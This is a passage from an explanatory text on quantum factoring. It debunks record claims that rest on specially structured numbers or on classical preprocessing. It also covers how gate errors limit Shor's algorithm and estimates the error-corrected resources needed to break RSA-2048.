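In December 2019 the start-up Zapata Computing announced that it had factored 1,099,551,473,989 on an IBM quantum computer. Karamlou, Simon and colleagues later reported in *Analyzing the Performance of Variational Quantum Factoring on a Superconducting Quantum Processor* (2020) that 24 rounds of classical simplification had left only three unknown bits, so the quantum computer had to choose among eight possible answers.

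It did so with the quantum approximate optimization algorithm, or QAOA. Each layer of the circuit turns the arrow of every possible answer by an angle that depends on its energy, then mixes the answers so that their arrows can reinforce or cancel one another. A classical computer adjusts two angles per layer to make low-energy answers more likely. For this number, the team ran the circuit with 144 combinations of angles for each layer, which took far more work than checking all eight answers on a classical computer would have.

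The factors, 1,048,589 and 1,048,601, are both slightly above 2^20 and again differ in only two binary places. Fermat's method finds them at the first step, because 1,048,595^2 exceeds the number by 36, a perfect square. Gutmann and Neuhaus suggest writing a claimed record number in binary to spot such cases. This number starts with a 1 followed by 14 zeros, which the product of two random primes would almost never do.

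The experiment was more useful as a test of hardware. Karamlou and colleagues also ran the method on 3,127, using four qubits, and on 6,557, using five, and compared the results with simulations of several kinds of noise. The main source of error was an unwanted interaction between neighbouring qubits, which the classical adjustment of the angles could not correct. The team reported that the machine did no better than random sampling on a fourth number, 297,491, even though this number also needed only four qubits.

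They found that classical simplification sometimes solves the whole problem, but the number of qubits needed after simplification generally grew in proportion to the length of N. Three qubits were therefore enough for a 13-digit number because of which number was chosen, so that result is no guide to how many qubits an ordinary RSA key would need.

### Ten qubits and a claim about RSA-2048

In December 2022, Yan and 23 colleagues in a Chinese group made a more alarming claim. *Factoring integers with sublinear resources on a superconducting quantum processor* reported factoring a 48-bit number with ten qubits and estimated that 372 qubits would be enough to challenge RSA-2048, at a time when IBM already had a 433-qubit machine.

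Their number, 261,980,999,226,229, had no obvious special structure, but it was small enough to be easy to factor. Fermat's method finds its factors, 15,538,213 and 16,860,433, in about 13,500 steps, which an ordinary computer completes almost instantly.

The group built on an algorithm by the mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr, which looks for pairs of whole numbers u and v for which u, v and the difference u − vN all have only small prime factors. With enough such pairs, a classical computer can combine some of them into two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. Computing greatest common divisors then usually gives the factors of N, as in the last step of Shor's algorithm.

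Finding the pairs is the hard part. Schnorr's algorithm represents them as points in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. Points close to a target correspond to pairs with a small difference u − vN. A small difference is more likely to have only small prime factors. A classical method finds a point near the target. Yan and colleagues then used QAOA to look for closer points among that point's neighbours, with one qubit per dimension. Ten dimensions give 1,024 neighbours, and a laptop can check them all.

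The estimate of 372 qubits relies on a disputed claim by Schnorr that the number of dimensions can grow more slowly than the length of N. For a 2,048-bit number, the group's formula gives 2 × 2,048 / 11, or about 372. The estimate does not include the time needed to find enough pairs. In *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier at first took the paper seriously but became much less worried once he learned that it relied on Schnorr's claim. He also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that the group had conceded in a single sentence of its conclusion that any quantum speedup was "unclear".

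Two Google researchers then tested the method. Khattar and Yosri (2023), in *A comment on "Factoring integers with sublinear resources"*, replaced the quantum step with an exhaustive classical search, which always finds the best neighbours. They also simulated the quantum version for numbers of up to 70 bits. The number of pairs needed is roughly twice the square of the number of dimensions, so their results for the exhaustive search show how close each attempt came:

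| Length of number | Dimensions | Pairs found | Pairs needed (approx.) | Exhaustive search | Simulated QAOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 12 | 291 | 290 | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| 63 bits | 15 | 452 | 450 | Succeeded | Failed |
| 70 bits | 23 | 1,064 | 1,060 | Succeeded | Failed |
| 80 bits | 26 | 1,295 | 1,350 | Failed | Not tried |
| 90 bits | 30 | 446 | 1,800 | Failed | Not tried |
| 100 bits | 28 | 33 | 1,570 | Failed | Not tried |

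The 80-bit attempt came close, but at 100 bits the search found only about 2% of the pairs it needed. A quantum optimizer cannot find more pairs than an exhaustive search of the same neighbours, so better quantum hardware would not make the method work at these lattice sizes. Larger lattices might supply more pairs, but they would require more qubits and a harder search. Other groups have since used Schnorr's approach for numbers of up to 100 bits. Willsch and colleagues consider it an open question whether the approach can work for large numbers.

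### Ten numbers as long as an RSA key

D-Wave sells quantum annealers, machines with thousands of superconducting qubits that search for low-energy states. Annealing resembles adiabatic computing, but the machine often ends in a state above the lowest one, so users repeat each run thousands of times. Users can set only how strongly each qubit favours 0 or 1 and how strongly certain pairs of qubits influence each other, and cannot apply arbitrary gates. Because the qubits interact only in pairs, energy functions with products of three or more unknowns require extra qubits.

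*Factoring larger integers with fewer qubits via quantum annealing with optimized parameters* (2019) reports factoring 1,005,973 on a quantum annealer, and its abstract concludes that annealers "may be close to cracking practical RSA codes". The factors, 997 and 1,009, are so close together that Fermat's method finds them at its first step.

*A First Successful Factorization of RSA-2048 Integer by D-Wave Quantum Computer* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), published online in December 2024, reported factoring ten 2,048-bit numbers. The abstract, but not the title, says that these were "special integers". As PostQuantum's *First Successful Factorization of RSA-2048 by Quantum Computer* explains, the two prime factors of each number were identical except for the binary digits worth 2 and 4.

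That leaves only two possibilities. If one prime has a 1 in both places and the other has a 0 in both, they differ by 2 + 4 = 6. If each prime has a single 1, they differ by 4 − 2 = 2. If x is the number halfway between the primes, they are either x − 3 and x + 3, with product x^2 − 9, or x − 1 and x + 1, with product x^2 − 1. So either N + 9 or N + 1 is a perfect square, and its square root is x, which gives both primes.

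Two small numbers with the same structure show how this works. For 1,927, adding 9 gives 1,936, which is 44^2, so the factors are 41 and 47. For 3,599, adding 1 gives 3,600, which is 60^2, so the factors are 59 and 61. The number in the 2012 experiment, 143, also has this structure, since 143 + 1 is 12^2. The 2,048-bit numbers of 2024 therefore had much the same structure as 143, with about 600 more decimal digits.

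The annealer could add only one bit of information, which was whether the difference was 2 or 6. The result has no bearing on real keys because two random 1,024-bit primes would practically never be so close. Gutmann and Neuhaus also note that key generation normally requires primes that are far apart.

A 2025 preprint by Abel Chen, which claims to factor 4,096-bit numbers with Shor's algorithm under certain conditions, uses numbers with another kind of convenient structure. Each of its twelve examples is the product of 2^n − 1 and 2^m + 1. In binary, such a number is a block of ones, then zeros, then the same block of ones, and anyone can read one factor directly off the digits because the block is that factor. For example, 119 is 1110111 in binary, and the block 111 is its factor 7.

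### A home computer, an abacus and a dog

Gutmann and Neuhaus repeated the D-Wave result with software for the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981. Its processor runs at about 1 MHz and has no multiply or divide instructions, but the program uses only comparisons, subtractions and shifts to find the square root of N + 9 one binary digit at a time. If the remainder is 0, the primes are 6 apart. If it is 8, they are 2 apart, because N + 9 is then x^2 + 8.

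The program and the number to be factored together take up 794 bytes. Gutmann and Neuhaus ran the program on an emulator that counts every processor cycle, and it factored all ten numbers correctly. Each took between 16.2 and 16.7 million cycles, or about 16.5 seconds on a real VIC-20. The emulator finished in under a second on a modern laptop.

The square-root method comes from a procedure for the abacus, so an abacus could in principle factor the 2,048-bit numbers too. It would need more than 600 columns, however, and the paper uses an ordinary abacus only for 15, 21 and 35. The paper also reports that a dog called Scribble was persuaded to bark three times, which gives a factor of both 15 and 21, and five times for 35. For the D-Wave numbers, a computer would take the square root and the dog would bark once or three times to give half the difference between the primes.

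Gutmann and Neuhaus meant the abacus and the dog to show that a correct factor of a huge number is as weak evidence as a factor of 15 if classical work or special structure has reduced the question to one bit. According to Neuhaus's university, they had a serious concern that attention to such records diverts resources from real security problems. Their rules for future claims would exclude all of these specially structured numbers.

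### What the experimenters claimed

Some of the researchers have a good defence. Gutmann and Neuhaus acknowledge that the groups that ran Shor's algorithm on 15, 21 and 35 did not claim records, and that the media made those claims later. Dattani and Bryans explained how a classical computer could solve their equations. Karamlou and colleagues presented factoring as a way to test how well a quantum computer runs QAOA, and much of their paper is about errors.

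The company's earlier announcement invited a more exciting interpretation. In *Quantum computing motte-and-baileys*, the computer scientist Aaronson cited it as an example of a pattern in which a start-up, when challenged, retreats to a modest claim while the public still believes the dramatic one. Journalists also encouraged dramatic interpretations. The article headlined *China breaks RSA encryption with a quantum computer, threatening global data security* was about a 22-bit number.

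Some of the large claims, though, came from the researchers themselves. Xu and colleagues called 143 a record, Yan and colleagues produced the figure of 372 qubits, and the 2019 annealing paper raised the prospect of breaking practical RSA. Wang and colleagues put "RSA-2048" in their title and concluded that D-Wave's annealer offers an effective way to attack RSA.

### The missing evidence of scaling

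Factoring a single large number cannot show that any of these methods threatens encryption. To show that convincingly, experimenters would have to factor many randomly chosen numbers of increasing length and count all the work, including classical simplification, repeated runs and checking the answers. That work would have to grow more slowly than the work of the best classical method. No experiment described here had done this by late 2026.

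In 2024, Willsch and colleagues tested D-Wave machines on 337 randomly generated factoring problems with up to 22 unknown bits. They used three ways of turning multiplication into an energy function and took about 10,000 readings for each number. All three methods beat random guessing on average, but their success rates appeared to fall exponentially as the number of unknown bits grew. For one method, the rate fell even faster than that of guessing.

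The best method represented each step of long multiplication by a small group of qubits laid out to match the chip's wiring. It factored numbers up to 3,844,417, with about one correct reading in 10,000. The largest number the other two methods factored was 1,042,441, which is 1,021^2 and can be factored by taking its square root on a pocket calculator.

These tests are a partial exception to Gutmann and Neuhaus's verdict that every quantum factoring has relied on special numbers or on a classical computer solving most of the problem beforehand. The problems were random, and the annealer had to find all the unknown digits. A classical computer still had to translate each problem into an energy function, but that is different from solving most of it. Another group used the same layout to factor 8,219,999 into 251 × 32,749, which Willsch and colleagues describe as the record for quantum hardware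 on a non-trivial number. This is a more genuine achievement than the 2,048-bit result, but the number is only 23 bits long, and dividing it by the primes in order finds 251 at the 54th attempt.

*General integer factorization algorithm based on Ising machine* (2025) proposes another universal method for machines that search for low-energy states. In September 2026, Zhang, Tan and Yu of Nanjing University reported a quite different approach in *Factoring six-digit integers with superconducting quantum circuits*. They used a single superconducting circuit, without entanglement or two-qubit gates. They tuned it with microwaves so that one of its energy levels would lie at zero if and only if two candidate numbers p and q multiplied to N. They then tried candidate pairs and looked for a signal at zero.

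This method amounts to testing possible factors, with a physical measurement in place of each multiplication. For the experiment's largest number, 113,569, the signal appeared for several pairs of possible factors, and a classical computer had to identify the correct one, 337 × 337. Because 113,569 is a perfect square, taking its square root would have given the answer immediately.

The method also needs finer control as N, the number to be factored, grows. For 113,569, the microwave settings for neighbouring candidates differed by about 15 kHz, while the uncertainty of those settings was already about 50 kHz. The spacing is 5 MHz divided by the square root of N, so for RSA-2048 it would be 5 MHz divided by about 2^1,024, far beyond the precision of any instrument. Zhang and colleagues write that the scaling of their method, and any practical advantage over classical factoring, "remain to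 be established".

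## Why errors stopped the runs at small numbers

No quantum computer has clearly factored a number larger than 15 with Shor's algorithm. Errors are the immediate cause. Every gate has some chance of going wrong, and a circuit that does the multiplications for 21, the next suitable number, needs over a hundred times as many gates as one for 15.

### From 21 gates to 2,405

Gidney explained the difference in August 2025 by comparing the multiplications. With a full-sized period register, 15 needs eight multiplications and 21 needs ten. With base 2, the circuits multiply by these constants:

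| Number | Constants for base 2 |
|---|---|
| 15 | 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 21 | 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4 |

Six of the eight constants for 15 are 1, and multiplying by 1 takes no gates. None of the ten constants for 21 is 1. They are the remainders when 2 raised to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is divided by 21, and the remainder is 1 only if the exponent is a multiple of the period, 6. None of these exponents is, so the circuit needs gates for all ten multiplications.

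For both numbers, the first multiplication needs only two controlled-NOT gates. The work register always starts at 1, so multiplying by 2 only has to turn 1 into 2, or 01 into 10 in binary. This reduces the remaining multiplications for 15 from two to one, but for 21 it removes only one in ten.

The last multiplication for 15, by 4, is the rotation of binary digits that the 2001 team used, and it takes only two Toffoli gates. It works because a digit pushed off the left end of a four-digit number is worth 16, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 15. In a five-digit register for 21, a digit pushed off the left end is worth 32, which leaves remainder 11, so rotation doesn't work and the circuit has to do arithmetic. Gidney knows of no circuit that multiplies by 4 modulo 21 with fewer than 41 Toffoli gates, and finding one with 41 took computationally intensive searches. Multiplying by 16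 takes the same number of gates, because it undoes a multiplication by 4.

| | 15 | 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications in the list | 8 | 10 |
| Multiplications by 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Nearly free | 1 | 1 |
| Full multiplications | 1 | 9 |
| Toffoli gates in each full multiplication | 2 | 41 |
| Entangling gates in the whole circuit | 21 | 2,405 |

The circuit for factoring 21 uses nine multiplications with 41 Toffoli gates each, or 369 in all. At six entangling gates per Toffoli, plus another 191 controlled-NOT gates, the total is 2,405 entangling gates. Gidney gives a total of 21 entangling gates for factoring 15, but the parts he lists, six two-qubit gates and two Toffoli gates, add up to only 18, probably because he left out the Fourier transform. Vandersypen and colleagues describe six controlled-NOT gates and two Toffoli gates for the multiplications alone, and a Fourier transform on three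 qubits adds three controlled rotations, which brings the total to 21. The team's shortcuts reduced the circuit they ran to about eleven two-qubit operations. On any of these counts, the circuit for 21 is more than a hundred times as large as the one for 15.

The jump is so big because factoring 15 takes unusually few gates. Skosana and Tame apply the general-purpose formula of 72n^3 gates to 21 and get 9,000. The same formula gives 4,608 for 15, so without special savings 21 would need only about twice as many gates. Every usable base for 15 allows these savings, so picking a harder base can't make it a fair test. Gidney's circuit for 21 is also heavily optimised. He thinks that if it were optimised only as much as is realistic for large numbers, 21 would need about 500 times as many gates as 15.

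The constants also help explain why Bagourd and colleagues got a clearer signal for 35 with base 8 than with base 4. With base 8, the constants are 8, 29 and then only 1s, so all but the first two multiplications drop out. With base 4, they are 4 and then 16 and 11 alternately, so every multiplication remains. Bagourd and colleagues attribute the difference to the shorter period and shallower circuit of a "friendly" base, and they ask experimenters to disclose how they chose their base.

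### How errors accumulate

Suppose that each entangling gate fails with probability p, independently of the others. One gate works with probability 1 − p, and a circuit of G gates runs without any error with probability (1 − p)^G. For the two circuits, this gives the following chances of an error-free run:

| Error rate per gate | 15 (21 gates) | 21 (2,405 gates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 3 in 100 billion |
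| 0.1% | 98% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 79% |

The result depends almost entirely on p times G, the average number of errors per run. When that average is 1, about 37% of runs are free of errors, and each increase of 1 in the average divides that share by about 2.7. Gidney points out that a circuit with a hundred times as many gates therefore needs an error rate a hundred times lower to do equally well. The circuit for 21 does about as well at an error rate of 0.01% as the circuit for 15 does at 1%.

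The error rate of a machine's best gate can lead readers to the wrong row of this table. Bagourd and colleagues report that the best two-qubit gates, in trapped ions, have error rates below 0.01%, but they call such figures "hero values" and put the effective rate in many multi-qubit machines much closer to 1%. A company can thus truthfully announce a gate with the error rate in the bottom row when its full machine's effective rate is about that of the top row.

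### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only gate errors, but qubits also decay while they wait. On the chip used in Amico and colleagues' 2019 runs, a qubit kept its value for 25 to 60 microseconds and the relative direction of its arrows for 20 to 100 microseconds. On the machine that Bagourd and colleagues used, the typical times were 188 microseconds for the value and 141 for the relative direction. If a circuit's gates run mostly one after another, most of the qubits are idle most of the time, and a long circuit accumulates more error than its gates alone cause.

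Reading out the result also adds errors, at a rate of about 5% in 2019 and 2.9% per qubit in 2025. The 2025 run on 21 had eleven qubits in its period register, and at that rate all eleven would be read correctly only 72% of the time. Readout errors grow more slowly than gate errors as N gets longer, because the period register grows in proportion to the length of N, while the number of gates grows roughly with the cube of that length.

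Errors are also not independent. A disturbance can hit several neighbouring qubits at once, and a badly calibrated gate makes the same mistake in every run. Repeating the run averages out random errors, but a constant error remains and can shift a peak in the results or create a false peak.

On the other hand, some errors do little harm. Markidis, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Informed Quantum Error Mitigation for Shor Order Finding with Fourier Neural Operators*, trace the effect of a single fault for N = 21 and base 2. The circuit skips the second multiplication, by 4, and leaves these remainders in the work register:

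| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 11 |
| Faulty | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 11 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The correct sequence repeats every six steps and the faulty one every twelve. With a ten-qubit period register, which has 1,024 possible outcomes, half of the results move to new peaks near 85, 427, 597 and 939, which suggest a period of 12. A user could still find the true period with software that also tests the divisors of each candidate, because 12 is a multiple of 6.

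Errors in the Fourier transform turn the arrows without changing the remainders, so the useful outcomes become less likely and the useless ones no longer cancel completely. A readout error can change the result by a large amount. Misreading the first of ten binary digits, for example, changes it by 512.

In *An exploration of the noise sensitivity of the Shor's algorithm*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) simulated the multiplication circuits for numbers of 4 to 9 bits and counted the places where an error left the output correct. Errors that only reverse the direction of an arrow did less damage than errors that flip a qubit between 0 and 1. For the milder type, the number of harmless places grew at the same rate as the number of places where an error could occur. Even so, extrapolating to 2,048 bits with noise biased towards one type, they predicted a minimum probability of about 1.4 ×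 10^-17 for a correct output. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but the result gives no reason to expect that the algorithm's natural tolerance could replace error correction.

The most important omission is repetition, which helps the experimenters. A classical computer can check any candidate period, so one good run among many bad ones is enough. If 9% of runs are free of errors, a user gets one in about eleven attempts. Only a third of error-free runs reveal a period of 6 directly, so finding it takes about 33 attempts. If only 3 runs in 100 billion are free of errors, a machine making a thousand attempts per second would need about a year to produce one. Repetition can therefore compensate only for a circuit that is slightly too long, because at an error rate of 0.1% per gate, every 2,300 additional gates multiply the number of attempts needed by ten.

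### How well the formula fits the experiments

Vandersypen and colleagues found that decoherence did more damage than faulty gates in their 2001 experiment. If the loss was exponential, each nucleus kept only 57% to 75% of its phase information by the end of the longest run, which took 0.72 seconds. A circuit a hundred times as long would have taken about a minute, and practically none of that information would have survived.

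Gate errors alone almost explain the flattened output of the 2019 attempt to factor 35. The two-qubit gates on Amico and colleagues' chip had error rates of 2% to 5%. Half of all runs contain an error after 14 gates at a 5% error rate, or after 35 gates at 2%.

The 2021 runs on 21 did worse than the formula predicts. The success rate of Skosana and Tame's final circuit was a little less than halfway from pure noise to a perfect machine. If its 25 controlled-NOT gates had caused the whole loss, each would have had an error rate of about 3%. At that rate, a circuit with 40 gates should still have kept more than a quarter of its signal, but their first version, which had more than 40, produced output that looked like uniform noise. Decay during its longer running time may explain the extra loss.

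More recent runs seem at first to have done far better than the formula predicts. In *When Noisy Quantum Order Finding Remains Recoverable for Shor's Algorithm*, Yang and Markidis (2026) analysed 680 sets of results from five IBM machines. Each set came from running a circuit 4,000 times. The circuits had between 118 and 2,681 two-qubit gates, with a median of 1,654. At an error rate of 0.27%, Bagourd and colleagues' figure for one of the five machines, a circuit of median size would finish without an error about once in 88 runs, or about 45 times in 4,000. Yet the standard classical procedure found the correct period in 310 of the 680 sets (45.6%).

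Repeated measurements and a check on the results made this possible. The software turned every measured outcome into a candidate period, discarded candidates that failed the check, and chose the remaining one that the most outcomes had produced. It still found the correct period of 6 in one almost flat set of results. In another set, which had clearly visible peaks, it chose a false period of 8 over the true period of 2, because every multiple of the true period passes the check.

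However, the 45.6% is not a success rate for factoring. Yang and Markidis used only the numbers 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and 127, which are each one less than a power of 2, and their bases were powers of 2. Every multiplication was therefore a rotation of digits, as with 15, and no period was longer than 7. For N = 3, the correct period, 2, is the only candidate that can pass the check, so random numbers would succeed every time. Testing random numbers for all six values of N would show how much of the 45.6% is due to the quantum computers.

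Markidis and colleagues then trained a neural network on simulated errors to recover more correct periods from such data. On 101 circuits run on the IBM machines, it raised the number of correct periods from 35 to 53. In simulations with general multiplications instead of rotations, the success rate rose from 19% to 34%. This kind of processing can help a noisy machine factor slightly larger numbers, but not very large ones. The method compares the output with the ideal pattern for every possible period below N, and for a number of cryptographic size that list would be impossibly long.

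### A proof that uncorrected noise wins in the end

Cai (2023), in *Shor's Algorithm Does Not Factor Large Integers in the Presence of Noise*, proved that one kind of noise, even at a very low level, would prevent a machine without error correction from factoring large numbers. He assumed that the multiplications are perfect and that errors occur only in the Fourier transform, whose gates turn arrows by a quarter of a circle, an eighth, a sixteenth and so on. Each gate misses its angle by a random amount, typically a fraction ε of the angle, so ε = 0.01 means a typical error of 1%.

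Cai showed that if the noise level ε is larger than a constant times n^(-1/3), where n is the length in bits of the number being factored, the chance of a useful outcome becomes exponentially small. As n grows, this holds for almost all pairs of random primes of equal length. The permitted error shrinks as n grows, so any fixed level of noise makes the algorithm fail for large enough numbers.

The proof uses the fact that a useful outcome is likely only because a huge number of arrows line up. Gate errors turn each arrow by an amount that depends on the binary digits of its exponent. Two long exponents usually differ in many digits, so their arrows pick up many different errors and drift apart. When they drift far enough, the arrows point in all directions and cancel.

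Cai and Young (2026), in *A Sharp Noise Threshold for Shor's Quantum Factoring and Discrete Log Algorithms*, found that the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the square root of (log n)/n, where n is the length of the number. The number of runs needed grows only as a power of n when the error is below this threshold, but faster than any power of n, for a substantial share of all primes, when the error is well above it. The chance of success falls roughly as exp(−c n ε^2), where c is a constant and ε is the size of the error. This has the same form as the formula for gate errors, with n in place of the number of gates and ε^2 in place of the error rate.

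The theorem describes what happens as numbers grow without limit, so it has little bearing on the keys people use today. Cai writes that it does not rule out a quantum computer that outperforms classical ones on numbers of some practical size. Factoring an RSA-2048 key requires a Fourier transform on 4,096 qubits. By the kind of bound Cai and Young use, a 1% error in every rotation would leave at least about a third of the ideal success rate. The noisy simulations by Willsch, Hanussek and their colleagues also suggest that the transform tolerates errors in these rotations well.

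The theorem assumes a fixed noise level, but error correction can reduce the noise. According to the threshold theorem, which several researchers proved in the 1990s, builders can make errors in logical qubits as rare as they like if the physical error rate is below a certain constant. Cai and Young accept that their result can be read as stating how much accuracy error correction must achieve.

The algorithm doesn't need the smallest angles either. Don Coppersmith of IBM showed in 1994 that a transform on 500 qubits can leave out every rotation smaller than about a millionth of a circle. By his estimate, this changes the probability of each useful outcome by only about 1%.

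Cai questions the threshold theorem's assumption that the mathematics of qubits describes nature with unlimited precision. He suspects that rotations below some tiny angle have no physical meaning, but he calls this view speculative and cites no experiment that shows such a limit. Even if he is right, the limit would protect RSA-2048 only if it were larger than the angles needed to factor it, which are not much smaller than a millionth of a circle.

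### Why the size of the number is a poor measure of progress

Bagourd and colleagues factored only 15 and 21, which they say much smaller machines had factored over two decades ago, and they conclude that progress in practical hardware "remains comparatively limited". The gate counts suggest that hardware could improve enormously without setting a new record. No product of two different odd primes lies between 15 and 21, so the next record after 15, whose circuit has 21 entangling gates, is 21, whose circuit has 2,405. Lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.2% raises the chance of an error-free run for 21 from 3 in 100 billion to almost 1%, which is still too low for most runs to finish without an error.

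After 21, larger numbers would be much easier to reach. Under the general-purpose formula, the work grows with the cube of the number's length, so another 115-fold increase in gates would take the record from five bits to about 24, or numbers in the millions. Records could therefore stay flat for decades and then climb steeply while the hardware improved at a constant pace. Going from 15 to 21 may be even harder than the gate counts suggest. Gidney considers error correction the most plausible way to run a hundred times as many gates, and its extra qubits could mean that factoring 21 takes ten thousand times the resources of factoring 15.

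Ranking experiments by the size of the number can also mislead. Yang and Markidis ran circuits for 127, well above 35, but 127 is prime and each multiplication only rotated seven binary digits. *Demonstration of a Logical Architecture Uniting Motion and In-Place Entanglement* (2025) returned to 15 with base 11, the easy case from 2001, as part of an experiment on logical qubits. The circuit needed only three qubits, and the experimenters described it as pre-compiled and distinguished it from a truly scalable version. The experiment is a step back from the 2001 base 7 run as a demonstration of factoring, but its hardware is part of the work on error correction that factoring any large number will require.

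Amico and colleagues saw more value in factoring as a test, arguing that factoring ever larger numbers, with bases whose periods are not powers of 2, provides a benchmark for quantum processors. This is reasonable if two machines run the same circuit and the experimenters publish the full output. The flattened output from their own run on 35 showed how much noise had built up, which a report of failure alone would not have shown.

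Gidney recommends following other developments until quantum computers can factor larger numbers. One is whether error-correcting codes become more reliable as they get larger. Another is whether builders can overcome the obstacles to running big machines, for instance by continuously replacing the atoms that a neutral-atom computer loses.

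## What it would take to factor RSA-2048

Factoring RSA-2048 would take about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, spread over nine or ten runs, according to *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025). Each run would use about 700 million Toffoli gates, equivalent to more than four billion two-qubit gates. Without error correction, a run would have a fair chance of success only if gates failed less than once in four billion operations. That error rate is about four million times lower than the 0.1% of good hardware in 2026. Every estimate for RSA-2048 therefore relies on error-corrected logical qubits.

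### How extra qubits lower the error rate

The surface code, the most thoroughly studied error-correcting code for this purpose, stores one logical qubit in a square patch of physical qubits. About half of them hold the data. The rest sit between them and repeatedly compare neighbouring data qubits, which reveals errors without revealing the stored value. After each round of checks, a classical program called a decoder works out which errors most likely occurred.

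The distance of a patch, d, is the number of data qubits along one side. Errors can change the stored value unnoticed only if they form a chain right across the patch. The decoder can usually repair shorter chains, but it may guess wrong once errors hit more than half of the qubits on such a path. It therefore takes at least (d + 1)/2 errors at about the same time to defeat the code, and the logical error rate per round is roughly

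0.1 × (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold, about 1% for the surface code. If p is above the threshold, a larger patch makes matters worse, because the additional qubits bring in errors faster than the code can correct them. If p is below it, the logical error rate falls exponentially as the distance grows. At p = 0.1%, each increase of 2 in the distance makes logical errors ten times rarer:

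| Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 1 in 1,000 rounds |
| 7 | 128 | 1 in 100,000 rounds |
| 11 | 288 | 1 in 10 million rounds |
| 15 | 512 | 1 in a billion rounds |
| 27 | 1,568 | 1 in a million billion rounds |

The qubit counts follow Gidney's formula of 2(d + 1)^2 per patch, which leaves some space between patches. At distance 3, the logical qubit is no better than the physical ones.

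Gidney calculates the distance that RSA-2048 requires from a run that lasts about 12 hours, or 43,200 seconds, and uses fewer than 1,600 patches, each with a million rounds of checks per second. Multiplying these numbers gives about 7 × 10^13 chances for a logical error. If the logical error rate is 10^-15 per round, about 93% of runs finish without one. The rough formula gives a required distance of 27. Gidney's projections, which he fitted to simulations, give 25, or 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit.

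The number of physical qubits needed per logical qubit depends heavily on the physical error rate. By the same formula, a machine with an error rate of 0.5%, still below the threshold, would need distance 93 and about 17,700 physical qubits for each logical qubit. At 0.01%, it would need distance 13 and 392 physical qubits.

With error correction, a circuit with ten times as many gates doesn't need physical gates with error rates ten times lower. If the physical error rate is 0.1%, increasing the code distance from 25 to 27 is enough, which takes only 16% more physical qubits.

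Toffoli gates need extra hardware because the surface code has no simple way to apply them. The machine has to prepare "magic states" in separate areas called factories, and each gate uses up one state. In Gidney's design, a factory first prepares states with an error rate of one in 10 million, then combines eight of them into one with an error rate below one in a trillion. Six factories together deliver one such state every 25 microseconds, and this pace largely determines the run time.

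### From a billion qubits to under a million

In 2012, Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that factoring RSA-2048 would take a billion physical qubits and about a day. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, reduced this to 20 million qubits and eight hours. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits with connections only between nearest neighbours, an error rate of 0.1%, one round of error checks per microsecond, and control electronics that take 10 microseconds to react to a measurement. The 2012 estimate assumed the same error rate and time per round, and electronics a hundred times faster, so the fifty-fold reduction in qubits did not come from more optimistic hardware assumptions.

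Part of the saving came from a variant of Shor's algorithm that Martin Ekerå and Johan Håstad published in 2017. It finds the sum of the two primes, p + q, instead of the period. For every usable base a, (p − 1)(q − 1) is a multiple of the period. It also equals N + 1 − (p + q), so a^(N+1) and a^(p+q) leave the same remainder when divided by N. For N = 77 and base 2, a classical computer calculates that 2^78 leaves remainder 36. The quantum computer then finds a small exponent, 18, that also gives 36. The primes add up to 18 and multiply to 77, so they are the solutions of x^2 − 18x + 77 = 0, which are 7 and 11. Because p + q has only about half as many digits as N, the circuit needs fewer multiplications.

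In May 2025, Gidney kept all the hardware assumptions of 2019 and reduced the estimate to under a million qubits and under a week. The biggest change was in the arithmetic. A work register for remainders modulo N needs at least 2,048 qubits, and specialists had widely assumed that nobody could avoid this. In 2024, Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way:

1. Choose thousands of small primes, each about 21 bits long in Gidney's version.
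2. Carry out the chain of multiplications modulo the first small prime, which takes a register of only about 21 qubits.
3. Add that prime's contribution to a running total, of which the machine keeps only the leading 33 binary digits.
4. Clear the small register and repeat for the next prime.

The total is only an approximation of a^x mod N, but it repeats almost exactly, which is enough for the algorithm. The machine goes through the exponent again for every small prime, so it can't recycle a single qubit in place of the period register. Gidney shortens that register to 1,280 qubits by using the Ekerå–Håstad method and spreading the work over about nine runs. He also cut the number of Toffoli gates from about 2 trillion in the 2024 version to 6.5 billion, though his 2019 design with Ekerå needed only 2.7 billion.

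His physical qubits divide up as follows:

| Part of the machine | Logical qubits or patches | Physical qubits for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period register, in dense storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Qubits in active use | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Factories and workspace | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

Dense storage adds checks that many patches share, so each patch can be smaller. The newer type of magic-state factory is also much smaller than the one in the 2019 design. Gidney rounds the calculated qubit count up to a million and the total run time, just under five days, up to a week.

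The longer run time explains little of the reduction. Gidney and Ekerå also described a slower version of their 2019 machine, with a single factory, that would take six days and still need 16 million qubits. Better algorithms and better use of the surface code cut that number to about one eighteenth for a run of about the same length. Gidney sees no way to reduce the qubit count another tenfold under the same hardware assumptions.

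### Smaller machines with more demanding hardware

The lower estimates of 2026 come from changing those assumptions. Several rely on quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, which store many logical qubits in one shared block. Each check still involves only a few physical qubits, but those qubits can be far apart, so the hardware needs more than connections between neighbours on a flat grid.

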